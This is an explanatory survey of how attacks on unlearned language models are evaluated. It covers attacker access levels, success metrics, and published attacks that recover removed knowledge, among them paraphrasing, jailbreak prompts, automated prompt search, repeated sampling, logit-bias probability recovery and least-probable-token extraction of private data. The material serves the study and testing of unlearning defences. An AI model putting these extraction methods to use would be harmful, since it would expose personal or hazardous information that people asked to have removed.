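# What access an attacker is assumed to have when knowledge removal from language models is tested

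## What a test of forgetting has to say about the attacker

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. A fact isn't stored in one place among those weights, so a developer can't delete a phone number from a model like a row from a database. The developer changes the weights and then has to check whether the knowledge is gone. One way is to have an attacker try to recover it, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to see and do.

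### Why and how developers remove knowledge

Developers may want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as expert biology that could help a person build a weapon. They may also want to remove personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to demand erasure of their data, and the survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the legal motives for unlearning. The third reason for removal is copyright, since a model may reproduce protected text word for word. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

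The data or facts that have to go form the forget set, and the rest forms the retain set. Exact unlearning throws away the original model and retrains without the forget set, so that the forget set has no influence on the new model. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the forget set and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning then requires

$$U(A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f),$$

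where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves chance, so two runs need not end in identical weights, but any given outcome must be equally likely on both sides. Agreement on a finite list of prompts doesn't establish this, as Xu, Du and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). Nor does exact unlearning guarantee that a fact disappears. If some document outside the forget set also contains the phone number, the retrained model may learn it again.

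Retraining a large model for every request is too expensive to be practical, according to Lee, Huang and colleagues in *MUSE* (2024). Developers therefore use approximate unlearning, which edits the existing weights to imitate the result of retraining or to suppress the knowledge. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set so that each step makes that text less probable, while a second term in the objective protects performance on the retain set. Theoretical guarantees for approximate methods bound how far the edited model's distribution may differ from the retrained model's. But the methods that come with proofs are mostly unusable at the size of a language model, according to Thaker, Hu and colleagues in *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, so developers have to rely on testing.

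Surveys of the field differ on how thorough the removal must be. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand real removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may only require suppressing the model's output. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, come close to reversing that order. They hold that hazardous knowledge calls for equivalence to a retrained model, and that personal data requires at least weakening the internal traces. Much of the disagreement disappears once the attacker is specified. Suppression may be enough against a member of the public who types questions into a chatbot, but it is a poor defence against someone who has downloaded the weights, an attacker Shankar and colleagues also consider.

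### One question on its way through a model

Suppose a user asks for the phone number of Ana Ruiz, an invented person whose number was in the training data. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute a new list for every token, and these intermediate lists are the model's hidden states, or activations. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

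$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole process until the answer is complete.

Attackers can differ in how much of the model's output they see. With text-only access, the attacker sends prompts and sees only the sampled text. With token-probability access, the attacker also sees the probabilities of the possible next tokens, or the logits used to compute them. Suppose the unlearned model puts 1% on the correct first digit and nearly all the rest on the opening of "I don't know". An attacker who sees only text needs about a hundred attempts, on average, for that digit to appear once, while one who sees the full list of probabilities finds it there after a single query.

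Activation access lets the attacker read the hidden states while the model runs, which matters if the number is still present in a middle layer and only the last layers keep it out of the output. An attacker with weight access has the weights and can change them, for instance by training the model further, or can alter the hidden states while the model runs.

Most of the literature uses the older labels black-box, grey-box and white-box, and uses them loosely. The black-box attacker in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) asks plain questions and reads the replies. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that sort inputs into classes, the black-box attacker receives the full vector of predicted probabilities. Grey-box is used even more loosely. Shankar and colleagues apply it to retraining on a small dataset, although this requires some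 way of changing the weights. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, extends it to an attacker who has all the parameters but lacks the training data. Two papers that both report "black-box robustness" may therefore have tested attackers with very different access.

### Goal, prior knowledge, access and budget

Security researchers describe an attacker in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues said that a threat model should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They were writing about inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, but the scheme also works for unlearning if capabilities are split into access and budget, since two attackers who both have the weights may have very different amounts of time and computing power. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,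 and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise lists computational effort separately from knowledge.

The attacker's goal may be to extract a single fact or a passage word for word, to recover competence in a whole field, or only to learn whether a given record was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference. Preventing one of these does not necessarily prevent the others. Lee and colleagues describe "over-unlearning", in which the model assigns the forgotten text an abnormally low probability, lower than it assigns to text it was never trained on. An attacker who cannot extract a patient's record from such a model may still infer from this low probability that the record was in the training data.

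Prior knowledge is what the attacker brings to the attack, such as part of the forget set, and is easily confused with access. The attacker in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) holds the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, and some of the data used for unlearning. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), Yan, Liu and Jiang formulate a version of the relearning attack that needs both the unlearned model's weights and some of the forget set. The attacker starts from the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $\theta_u + \delta$ fit a small subset of the forget set. Carlini and colleagues add that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, because a method is hard to keep secret.

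The budget is how many queries, guesses and steps of further training the attacker can use, and how much computing time. The term "attack budget" refers only to guesses. It is the number of candidate answers the attacker may produce and still count as successful.

### What "permitted" has to mean

Elicitation means getting a model to yield knowledge it still holds, by any permitted means. It suggests a standard for removal: knowledge counts as removed only if no permitted attacker recovers it. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) puts much the same standard in the mouth of the person who asks for removal, who cares only whether the model can still reproduce the information or reason correctly about it, adversarial attempts included. If $P$ is the set of permitted attackers and $M$ the model, the standard reads

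$$\text{Removed}_P(M) \iff \text{every attacker } a \in P \text{ fails to recover the knowledge from } M.$$

Whether a model passes depends largely on who is in $P$. Suppose the developer has trained the model to reply "I don't know" when asked for Ana Ruiz's number. If $P$ contains only people who ask in the developer's own words, the number counts as removed, but people who rephrase the question may still get it. Every model passes if $P$ is empty, including the original. If $P$ includes an attacker who may train the model on the phone number itself, every model fails, even one that never saw the number, because the attacker can teach it the number and then ask for it. Carlini and colleagues had this problem in mind when they wrote that defences without a threat model are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

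Xu and colleagues avoid it by making the tester declare the conditions in advance. A residual score $V_{p,a,h}$ measures how much of the target comes through on path $p$, under attack condition $a$, at time $h$ after the removal. The model passes only if the score stays below a stated threshold for every declared combination and collateral damage stays within set limits. A pass then supports a claim only about those paths, attacks and times. Even within those bounds, one successful attack refutes the claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because a better attack may exist.

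### When a list of guesses counts as recovery

The standard also needs a definition of "recovers". Earlier work often credited the attacker only when the secret came out in one shot. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, who went on to extract supposedly deleted facts from edited models, thought this too demanding of the attacker. In their definition the attacker runs some procedure on the model and ends up with a candidate set $C$ of $B$ possible answers, and the attack succeeds if the true answer is anywhere in the set. Over $N$ questions, with $y_i$ the true answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ the candidate set for it,

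$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the fraction of questions whose answer is in the list.

Suppose an attack on the unlearned model produces ten candidate numbers for Ana Ruiz, in order of plausibility, and the real one is seventh. AttackSuccess@1 is 0 and AttackSuccess@10 is 1. Patil and colleagues justify the second verdict with three attackers:

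- The password guesser doesn't know the answer but can check up to $B$ guesses. Here that means ringing ten numbers and asking for Ana.
- The parallel pursuer has no need to check. Someone who wants to harass her can send the same message to all ten numbers, and one of them reaches her.
- The data owner or regulator already knows the number and wants it unobtainable. Ana sees it on a list of ten and reasonably concludes that the developer hasn't deleted it.

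With more people, the measure becomes a rate. If three of four people's true numbers come first, seventh and twelfth on their lists, and the fourth person's is missing, AttackSuccess is 25% at $B=1$, 50% at $B=10$ and 75% at $B=20$. A percentage therefore means little without its $B$, and the right $B$ depends on the harm. $B=3$ suits an account that locks after three wrong passwords, while a sender of bulk messages can try thousands of candidates.

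A long enough list of guesses will contain the right answer even if the model no longer knows it. How much this matters depends on how many answers were possible to begin with. There are ten million seven-digit numbers, so ten blind guesses succeed once in a million tries, and an attack that does far better is drawing on information from somewhere. For a yes-or-no fact, a list of two guesses always succeeds, so its success is no evidence that the model kept the fact. A sound test runs the same attack on a model that never learned the fact and compares the success rates. Xu and colleagues ask for something close to this. They want recovery scores reported together with the access, the sampling budget and the reference used to identify leftover knowledge. Patil and colleagues also measure damage to the model's other knowledge, since a developer could defeat every attack by erasing everything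 the model knows.

### Two axes of access

An attacker's access varies in two ways, by how deep it reaches into the model and by whether it includes only the unlearned model or also the original. An attacker with two-checkpoint access can query or hold both models, or has saved outputs of the original. This allows a comparison attack, which recovers removed data from the difference between the two models.

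| Depth of access | Unlearned model only | Original model as well |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Sampled answers | Answers to the same prompt before and after removal |
| Token-probability | Probabilities or logits of next tokens | The shift in each token's probability |
| Activation | Hidden states during a run | The shift in hidden states on the same prompt |
| Weight | Weights to inspect, alter or retrain | The exact change that unlearning made to the weights |

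*TRACE* (2026), a method for reconstructing removed text, shows that one attack can belong in more than one row. Its attacker always has both versions of the model. If the attacker also has the parameters, they can compare the two models' token embeddings to make a short list of tokens likely to occur in the removed text. With only token probabilities, the attacker must search the entire vocabulary, which works less well but still recovers some of the text.

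The levels of access within each column nest, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model and read everything it computes. Access can't be ranked from weak to strong across the columns, because a reader of old chat transcripts and a holder of the new weights each have something the other lacks. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* leaves out the right-hand column, on the ground that a compliant operator takes the original model offline as soon as the update is ready. That is a fair description of a well-run hosted service, but users still have any answers they saved and any weights they downloaded before then.

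### The benchmarks and their hidden attackers

Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence on unlearning. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, so a model could have learned the facts only by fine-tuning on those pairs. MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books and scores six properties, including verbatim recall, privacy leakage and the ability to handle successive removal requests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests for hazardous knowledge with expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

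Each scoring rule implies an attacker, but Thaker and colleagues found that most unlearning papers don't describe one. The verbatim test in MUSE supplies the opening of a forgotten passage and checks the continuation, which fits a text-only attacker who already has part of the text. TOFU's "truth ratio" compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a paraphrased right one, so it needs token probabilities and an evaluator who knows the answer, much like the data owner in Patil and colleagues' work. WMDP supplies four options, including the right one. Blind guessing scores 25%, and a wrong choice is hard to interpret because, as *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes, the same multiple-choice result can come from quite different behaviour after unlearning. None of these standard scores involves an attacker who changes the weights.

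## Seeing only the text the model writes

An attacker with text-only access and nothing from the original model is roughly in the position of anyone who uses a chatbot through its website. The definition limits only what the attacker sees. It doesn't specify how many prompts the attacker sends, whether each one builds on the last reply, whether a second language model writes them, or what the attacker already knows about the removed material.

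The amount of removed knowledge recovered depends on the text-only attack. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tested the same unlearned models with four such attacks. One model had been unlearned with a variant of negative preference optimization (NPO), a common method that trains a model away from its old answers. Paraphrased questions recovered 39.6% of the removed knowledge from it, conversations over several turns 45.2%, and sampling at different levels of randomness 47.1%. Jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals, recovered 53.6%. The attacks ranked in the same order for all four unlearning methods compared.

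### Ordinary questions in another form

In 2024, when most papers specified no attacker, Thaker and colleagues tested unlearned models against the weakest attacker they thought reasonable, a benign user who asks coherent English questions on the benchmark's topic and does no optimisation. One of their tests joined two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions, classified one such pair as harmless, and the model named both authors. A model trained to decline refused both questions. Refusing both was the more common failure across the test, so the single leak doesn't show how often leaks occur.

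Thaker and colleagues also passed the TOFU benchmark without changing a model. Their filter replaced the output with an apology whenever a forgotten author's name appeared in the question or answer. It blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the forget-set questions and left every retained answer intact. An attacker who sees only text can't easily tell such a filter from real removal.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tests translation, rephrasing and five-shot prompts, which put five solved questions from another subject before the real one. It applies these attacks to models unlearned with LLMU, which uses gradient ascent, and RMU, which scrambles the hidden states that hazardous text produces. A Llama model unlearned on biology with LLMU scored 11.7% on biology questions. Adding five solved chemistry questions to the prompt raised this to 39.6%, compared with 69.6%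 for the original model.

The largest reported increase, 1,750%, came mainly from the model answering more often, not more accurately. Its score on cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8% after translation into Farsi, which is still below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Before translation, the model failed to pick any option on nearly every question. When it did pick one, it was right 51.4% of the time before translation and 46.8% after, close to the original model's 46.6%.

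How well unlearning works depends on the form of the question, which *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* traces to the form of the training examples. Its experiments covered facts about 200 famous people. Rejection tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with replies such as "I don't know", cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank versions and 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on running text cut it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank versions and 20% on multiple choice. A model that has learned to avoid "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth can still answer "A" when 1947 is option A, because the training didn't make the letter A less likely. These figures come from the model's probabilities, so a 5% cut doesn't translate directly into how often a text-only attacker gets the answer.

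Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested models on paraphrases held back from the unlearning process. Between 77% and 87% of the candidate models produced by loss-based methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, retained the facts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) examined SimNPO, a simplified NPO, which scored 0.999 out of 1 on TOFU's measure of resemblance to a retrained model. Eight groups of adversarial prompts, applied to 40 forgotten questions, still succeeded 74.7% of the time on average. Success meant a leakage score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average includes partial leaks. One prompt that only invoked authority recovered an author's birthplace exactly.

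### Step-by-step questioning

An attacker can also try to recover a forgotten fact by asking about related facts. Sleek, the attack that Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) present in *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, uses a second language model to plan the questions. The attacker gives this model the forgotten question and tells it to think step by step. The attacker then splits the second model's answer into separate facts, turns each fact into new questions and puts these to the unlearned model. People remove questions that don't bear on the target, and the remaining questions are used to generate more. Some of the unlearned model's replies state the forgotten fact outright, while others hint at it or allow the attacker to infer it.

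Sinha and colleagues attacked a Llama model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, and 62.5% of the prompts retrieved forgotten facts. This is a share of prompts, so we can't tell from it what fraction of the facts the attack recovered.

The bigger problem is that the helper model still contains information about Harry Potter. One sample question, whether Minerva McGonagall taught Transfiguration to Harry Potter, already contains the answer, so a model with no knowledge of the books could say yes and be right. Asking who taught Transfiguration would be a much better test. Sleek is good evidence that related questions can get around a refusal, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could do without a model that still contains the material. If the target were Ana Ruiz's phone number, an attacker whose helper model contained the number would not need the attack.

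### Automated search for prompts

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human attacker with an evolutionary search. One language model writes many variants of a question about the removed knowledge, for instance with role-play or an unusual output format. The unlearned model answers them all, and a judge model compares each answer with the true one and gives it a leakage score from 0 to 1. The first model then rewrites the highest-scoring prompts, drastically if they scored badly and lightly if they nearly worked. The first round has 1,500 variants. In four more rounds, the model rewrites the top 20, 12, 8 and 5 prompts between 40 and 80 times each, for up to 4,220 prompts per question.

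On 400 TOFU questions, asking in the original wording recovered between 0% and 4.75% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method, while REBEL recovered between 8.25% and 60%. For some methods, much of the gain came from repeated sampling alone. SimNPO leaked on 2% of the questions when asked plainly and on 45.25% over a thousand samples without any feedback, so REBEL's search added about 15 points. IdkDPO, which trains the model to say it doesn't know, leaked on 0% when asked plainly, 4.75% with repeated sampling and 22% under REBEL, so the search accounted for most of the gain.

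REBEL's highest success rate, 93%, is on WMDP's biology questions, but that version of the attack uses more than the text the model writes. It scores each prompt using the logits of the answer options and shows the resulting probabilities to the prompt writer.

Even in the TOFU version, the model that writes the attacker's prompts is given the hidden answer, which an outsider would not have. REBEL's attacker most resembles Patil and colleagues' data owner. Part of the answer may end up in a prompt, and the judge could then mistake it for knowledge the unlearned model had retained. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations do put substantial new information into the model they test. A control run on a model that never learned the facts would show how much of REBEL's success comes from answers leaked in the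 prompts.

### Repeated sampling

The easiest way to strengthen an attack is to send the same prompt repeatedly. Benchmarks mostly use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so the same prompt can give different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that these less likely answers can contain a secret that greedy decoding never outputs. Once the sampler happens to pick the first token of the secret, such as the first digit of Ana's number, the model often gives the remaining tokens high probability.

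Their measure takes $k$ answers to the same question, scores each from 0 to 1 for how much of the secret it contains, and keeps the highest score:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right].$$

If an answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability of at least one leak. For a question that leaks with probability $p$ per sample, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$ and 16 samples,

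$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56.$$

An attacker who asks 16 times would get the answer more than half the time from a model that outputs it on only 5% of single tries.

This assumes that every question leaks at the same rate, which real models don't seem to do. In an audit of LUNAR, a method that redirects hidden states so that the model claims not to know, about 5% of single answers leaked, but 16 samples exposed only about 30% of the questions. The likely explanation is that the leaks are concentrated. Suppose a third of the questions leak 15% of the time and the others never do. The average per sample is still 5%, but 16 samples now expose

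$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 - 0.85^{16}\right) \approx 0.31.$$

A single average can therefore hide a group of badly protected facts. If Ana's number is in the leaky third, an attacker with 16 tries gets it 93% of the time.

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and used them to estimate leakage for up to 128 samples. The table gives some of their results on TOFU. An answer scores 1 if it implies the true answer and 0 otherwise. GradDiff, in the last row, is a form of gradient ascent.

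| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The model in the retrained row never saw the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 samples. Many TOFU facts, such as an author's field, are easy to guess, so the other rows should be compared with this baseline. NPO's 74.5% is only 12 points above it. A question from MUSE shows the same thing on real news. Asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, a model retrained without the article gave the right number, 669, within 64 samples.

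RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaking answers to the forget set. Its score of 4.1% at 128 samples is excellent if the aim is to suppress the answers. But the retrained model scores 62%, so the unlearned model must be avoiding correct answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes produce. The result is therefore not equivalent to retraining, and an attacker might be able to notice the avoidance.

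Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. At $p = 0.2$ this excludes rare tokens, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat however many samples they drew. Raising $p$ to 1 exposed the answers even at a low temperature, which normally keeps sampling close to the most likely answer. A test at $p = 0.2$ is therefore poor evidence about a service whose users can set $p$ themselves.

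### When the attacker doesn't know the question

All the attacks above assume that the attacker already knows the forgotten question. Someone who asks for Ana Ruiz's phone number already knows that she exists and suspects that the model had her number. But sometimes the question itself is secret. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses only when a question connects that patient with that treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

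Their attack, Targeted Active Search, works under strict text-only access. The attacker has no forget set and no original model, only a supply of retained questions, meaning questions known not to be in the forget set. The search goes as follows:

1. The attacker collects names from the retained questions and turns the questions into templates, such as "Where was [name] born?"
2. The attacker tries names in templates and scores how closely each reply resembles a refusal.
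3. For every name and template, the attacker keeps a probability distribution that reflects the refusals so far. Before each query the attacker draws a random value from every distribution and uses the name and template with the highest draws. Most queries then go to suspicious names, but neglected ones still get a chance.
4. The attacker questions the leading names equally often, picks the winner, puts it into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

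Au and colleagues tried this on three model families, three unlearning methods (NPO, LUNAR and direct preference optimization) and three benchmarks (TOFU, DUSK and PISTOL). PISTOL concerns relations between pairs of entities. When a model had forgotten one entity or one pair, the search identified it in every setting. It then reconstructed 86% of the forgotten questions on DUSK, 87% on TOFU and 95% on PISTOL. On TOFU it used at most 5,000 queries, out of about 804,000 possible combinations of name and template.

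Low leakage of answers gave no protection. NPO's answers on PISTOL shared no words with the correct ones, a perfect score by the usual standard, yet the attack recovered 96% of the forgotten questions. However, a forgotten name enters the pool only if it also appears in the retained questions. A reconstructed question counts as correct if a judge model rates it as covering the same topic, even if the wording differs. Roughly a third to two-fifths of the reconstructed questions were false alarms, depending on the benchmark.

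*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) appears to show the opposite. It reports identifying forgotten examples in 258 unlearned models with up to 99% accuracy, but that figure requires access to the weights. *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), a version of the same study, gives results by access level. The attacker received five candidate questions, one of which the model had unlearned. An attack using gradients, which show how each weight would change in training on a question, picked the right one 99% of the time. When GPT-4 instead read the model's answers and guessed, it was right 22.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. Attacks using log-probabilities, which the study also classes as "black-box", did no better.

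The two results are compatible. Mou and colleagues chose an unlearning setup that made the model give a different but plausible answer to the forgotten question, so there was little for GPT-4 to detect. Au and colleagues attacked models that refuse, and could ask them hundreds or thousands of questions. A plausible false answer seems to hide the forgotten question better than a refusal does, though it also misinforms the user. It may not hide the unlearning itself, since *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect from a model's text alone whether it has undergone unlearning.

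*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) turns this kind of detection into a test. It compares a model's replies to forgotten questions with its replies to similar questions about invented authors who appear nowhere in the training data. If removal left no trace, an attacker who sees one reply of each kind should pick out the forgotten question only half the time.

### How much a failed attack proves

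Shankar and colleagues argue that a good benchmark score describes suppression under restricted conditions and says little about security, since the benchmark's prompts don't adapt to the defence. More generally, any attack gives only a lower bound on what can be recovered. Let $R_a$ be the share of the removed knowledge that attack $a$ recovers, beyond what the same attack gets from a model that never learned it. If $T$ is the set of attacks the tester tried and $X$ the set of all attacks possible with text-only access, then

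$$\max_{a \in T} R_a \le \sup_{a \in X} R_a.$$

The developer wants to know how much knowledge the model kept, which can be much more than a test reveals. IdkDPO's score was 0% with plain questions and 22% with REBEL, before any correction for guessing or for hints in the prompts. Without that correction, the score may not be a lower bound on what the model kept.

Repeated failure to extract the knowledge with one fixed prompt does put a statistical upper limit on that prompt's leak rate. If 200 independent samples contain no leak, the tester can be 95% confident that the leak rate per sample is below about 1.5%, since $0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$. But a rate just under 1.5% would still produce a leak within 128 samples about 85% of the time, and within a thousand almost certainly. The limit also holds only for that wording and those sampling settings, so the tester would need new samples to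 set a limit for the same question in Farsi.

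## Seeing the probabilities behind the text

An attacker who draws 200 samples and sees no leak still can't rule out a leak rate of nearly 1.5%. An attacker who can see token probabilities doesn't have to estimate the rate by sampling, because the service returns the model's probabilities along with the text. Most services that return probabilities give them as logarithms, called log-probabilities.

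### Grades of access

How much this reveals depends on which probabilities the service reports. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, who used next-token probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, distinguish several grades of access much like these:

- **The chosen token.** The attacker learns how confident the model was in what it wrote, but very little about the alternatives.
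- **The top few tokens, often five.** The attacker sees a forgotten answer only if it ranks that high.
- **The full vocabulary.** The attacker sees a score for every possible next token, of which there may be 100,000. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, knew of no commercial service that offered this.

Some services also let the user add a number, called a bias, to a token's logit before the softmax. They can offer this control with any of these grades of access, or with plain text output. Adding the same large bias to all ten digits forces the model to answer with a digit and leaves the digits' order of probability unchanged. A model that normally says "I don't know" when asked for Ana Ruiz's number would have to give its best guess at the first digit.

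### Working out a hidden probability

The bias control also lets an attacker calculate the probability of a token that the service would not otherwise report. Suppose token $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the attacker adds a bias $B$ to its logit. The softmax formula gives the new probability:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i e^B}{1 - p_i + p_i e^B}.$$

If $B$ is large enough, the token rises into the reported list. The attacker reads $p_i'$ and solves for the original value:

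$$p_i = \frac{p_i'}{p_i' + e^B(1 - p_i')}.$$

For example, if a bias of 10 produces a reported probability of 68.8%, the original probability was about 1 in 10,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) give a version of this formula for several tokens at once in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They found this version numerically unstable at large biases, where $p_i'$ is so close to 1 that rounding errors dominate. To avoid this, they compare the token with a reference token that has no bias, which takes one extra query to get the reference token's original probability.

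A service that reports only the top token's probability gives away nearly as much. The attacker searches for the smallest bias $\beta$ that makes token $i$ the model's first choice. At that point the two tokens are level, so

$$\log p_i = \log p_{\text{top}} - \beta.$$

Each query halves the remaining range, so finding $\beta$ to within 0.01 in a range of 100 takes about 14 queries. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as possible through OpenAI's API.

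Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of recovering all the logits for a prompt. The table gives the average cost per token for three attacks, all of which use a bias control.

| What the service reports | Queries per token | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability, with biases limited to 0 and −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

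At these rates, recovering the probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries with the top five log-probabilities and 370,000 with text alone. An attacker looking for one phone number needs the probabilities of only the ten digits at each position.

The full list of probabilities also gives an attacker information about the model's last hidden state, from which the model computes the logits. This state has far fewer entries than the vocabulary, perhaps 4,096 against 100,000. Nazir and colleagues prove that a suitable set of token probabilities, one more than the number of entries in the state, determines it up to an unknown linear transformation. The attacker does not get the earlier hidden states this way.

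### The saving over repeated sampling

In principle, an attacker who sees only text could reconstruct these probabilities. The service samples its text from them, so an attacker with unlimited samples could count how often each answer appears. This assumes that the service samples from the full distribution, since top-p sampling may exclude an unlikely token altogether.

Seeing the probabilities reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Suppose the unlearned model gives Ana's real number with probability 1 in 10,000. An attacker who only samples needs 10,000 samples on average to see it once, and has a 37% chance of not seeing it in that many. Measuring its probability to within about 10% takes roughly a million samples. Scoring the number directly takes one or two queries per token, or at most 14 if each of the seven digits is a token. In an experiment by Morris and colleagues, searching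 with a bias also extracted useful information in fewer queries than sampling did, because much of that information was in words too unlikely to appear in samples.

However, an attacker who uses probabilities must supply candidate answers to score. An attacker who draws 10,000 samples eventually sees the number without supplying any, even if they can't tell that it is the right one. Supplying candidates is easy for a blood type and manageable for a phone number, which the attacker can build up digit by digit. It is much harder for the steps of a laboratory procedure, which a model could describe in countless ways.

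Long answers are also difficult to interpret. The log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over its tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) sets out:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

If a model gives every token of a 100-token passage a probability of 90%, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage word for word, even though the probability of the whole passage is only about 1 in 38,000. A low passage probability is therefore weak evidence of forgetting until the tester compares it with the probabilities of other passages of the same length, or with the probability that a model that never saw the text gives the same passage.

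### Answers that unlearning pushes too low

Some unlearning methods make the right answer so improbable that an attacker can identify it by its low probability. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on invented people's postcodes, birth years, blood types and social insurance numbers, then unlearned some of them. Their attacker knows the unlearning method and the format of the answer. For a Canadian postcode, which alternates letters and digits, the attacker considers only the letters or only the digits at each position and picks the least probable one.

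A model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent wrote nonsense when asked for the postcodes, and it scored 100% on forgetting. But picking the least probable characters recovered about 97% of the postcode information. The same method recovered nothing from a model retrained without those postcodes, so the recovery wasn't luck. The 97% appears to be measured in characters, and the forget set covered only five people, with four questions about each.

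The opposite rule, picking the most probable permitted token, worked on models trained to decline. It reduced the forgetting score for birth years from 82% to 3%. NPO was more resistant, although a search that kept many candidates still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. An attacker who doesn't know the unlearning method can try both rules and submit two guesses.

Hu and colleagues call their audit "white-box", but these attacks use only logits. If a service reports five log-probabilities, offers a bias control and lets the user begin the model's answer, an attacker could rank all the permitted characters for one postcode in about 30 queries. Sampling would not work, because the attacker is looking for the answer the model is least likely to give.

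*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) measured how low these probabilities can go. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people and then applied unlearning to 48 of them. A GPT-2 model that had never learned these facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0, or roughly 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the average was −33 or −36, depending on the run. At −33, an attacker would need about 200 trillion samples to see the city once. Part of the fall was general damage, because NPO also lowered the scores for people neither model had been taught about. Even so, every unlearned model gave the forgotten cities much lower scores than the never-taught model did.

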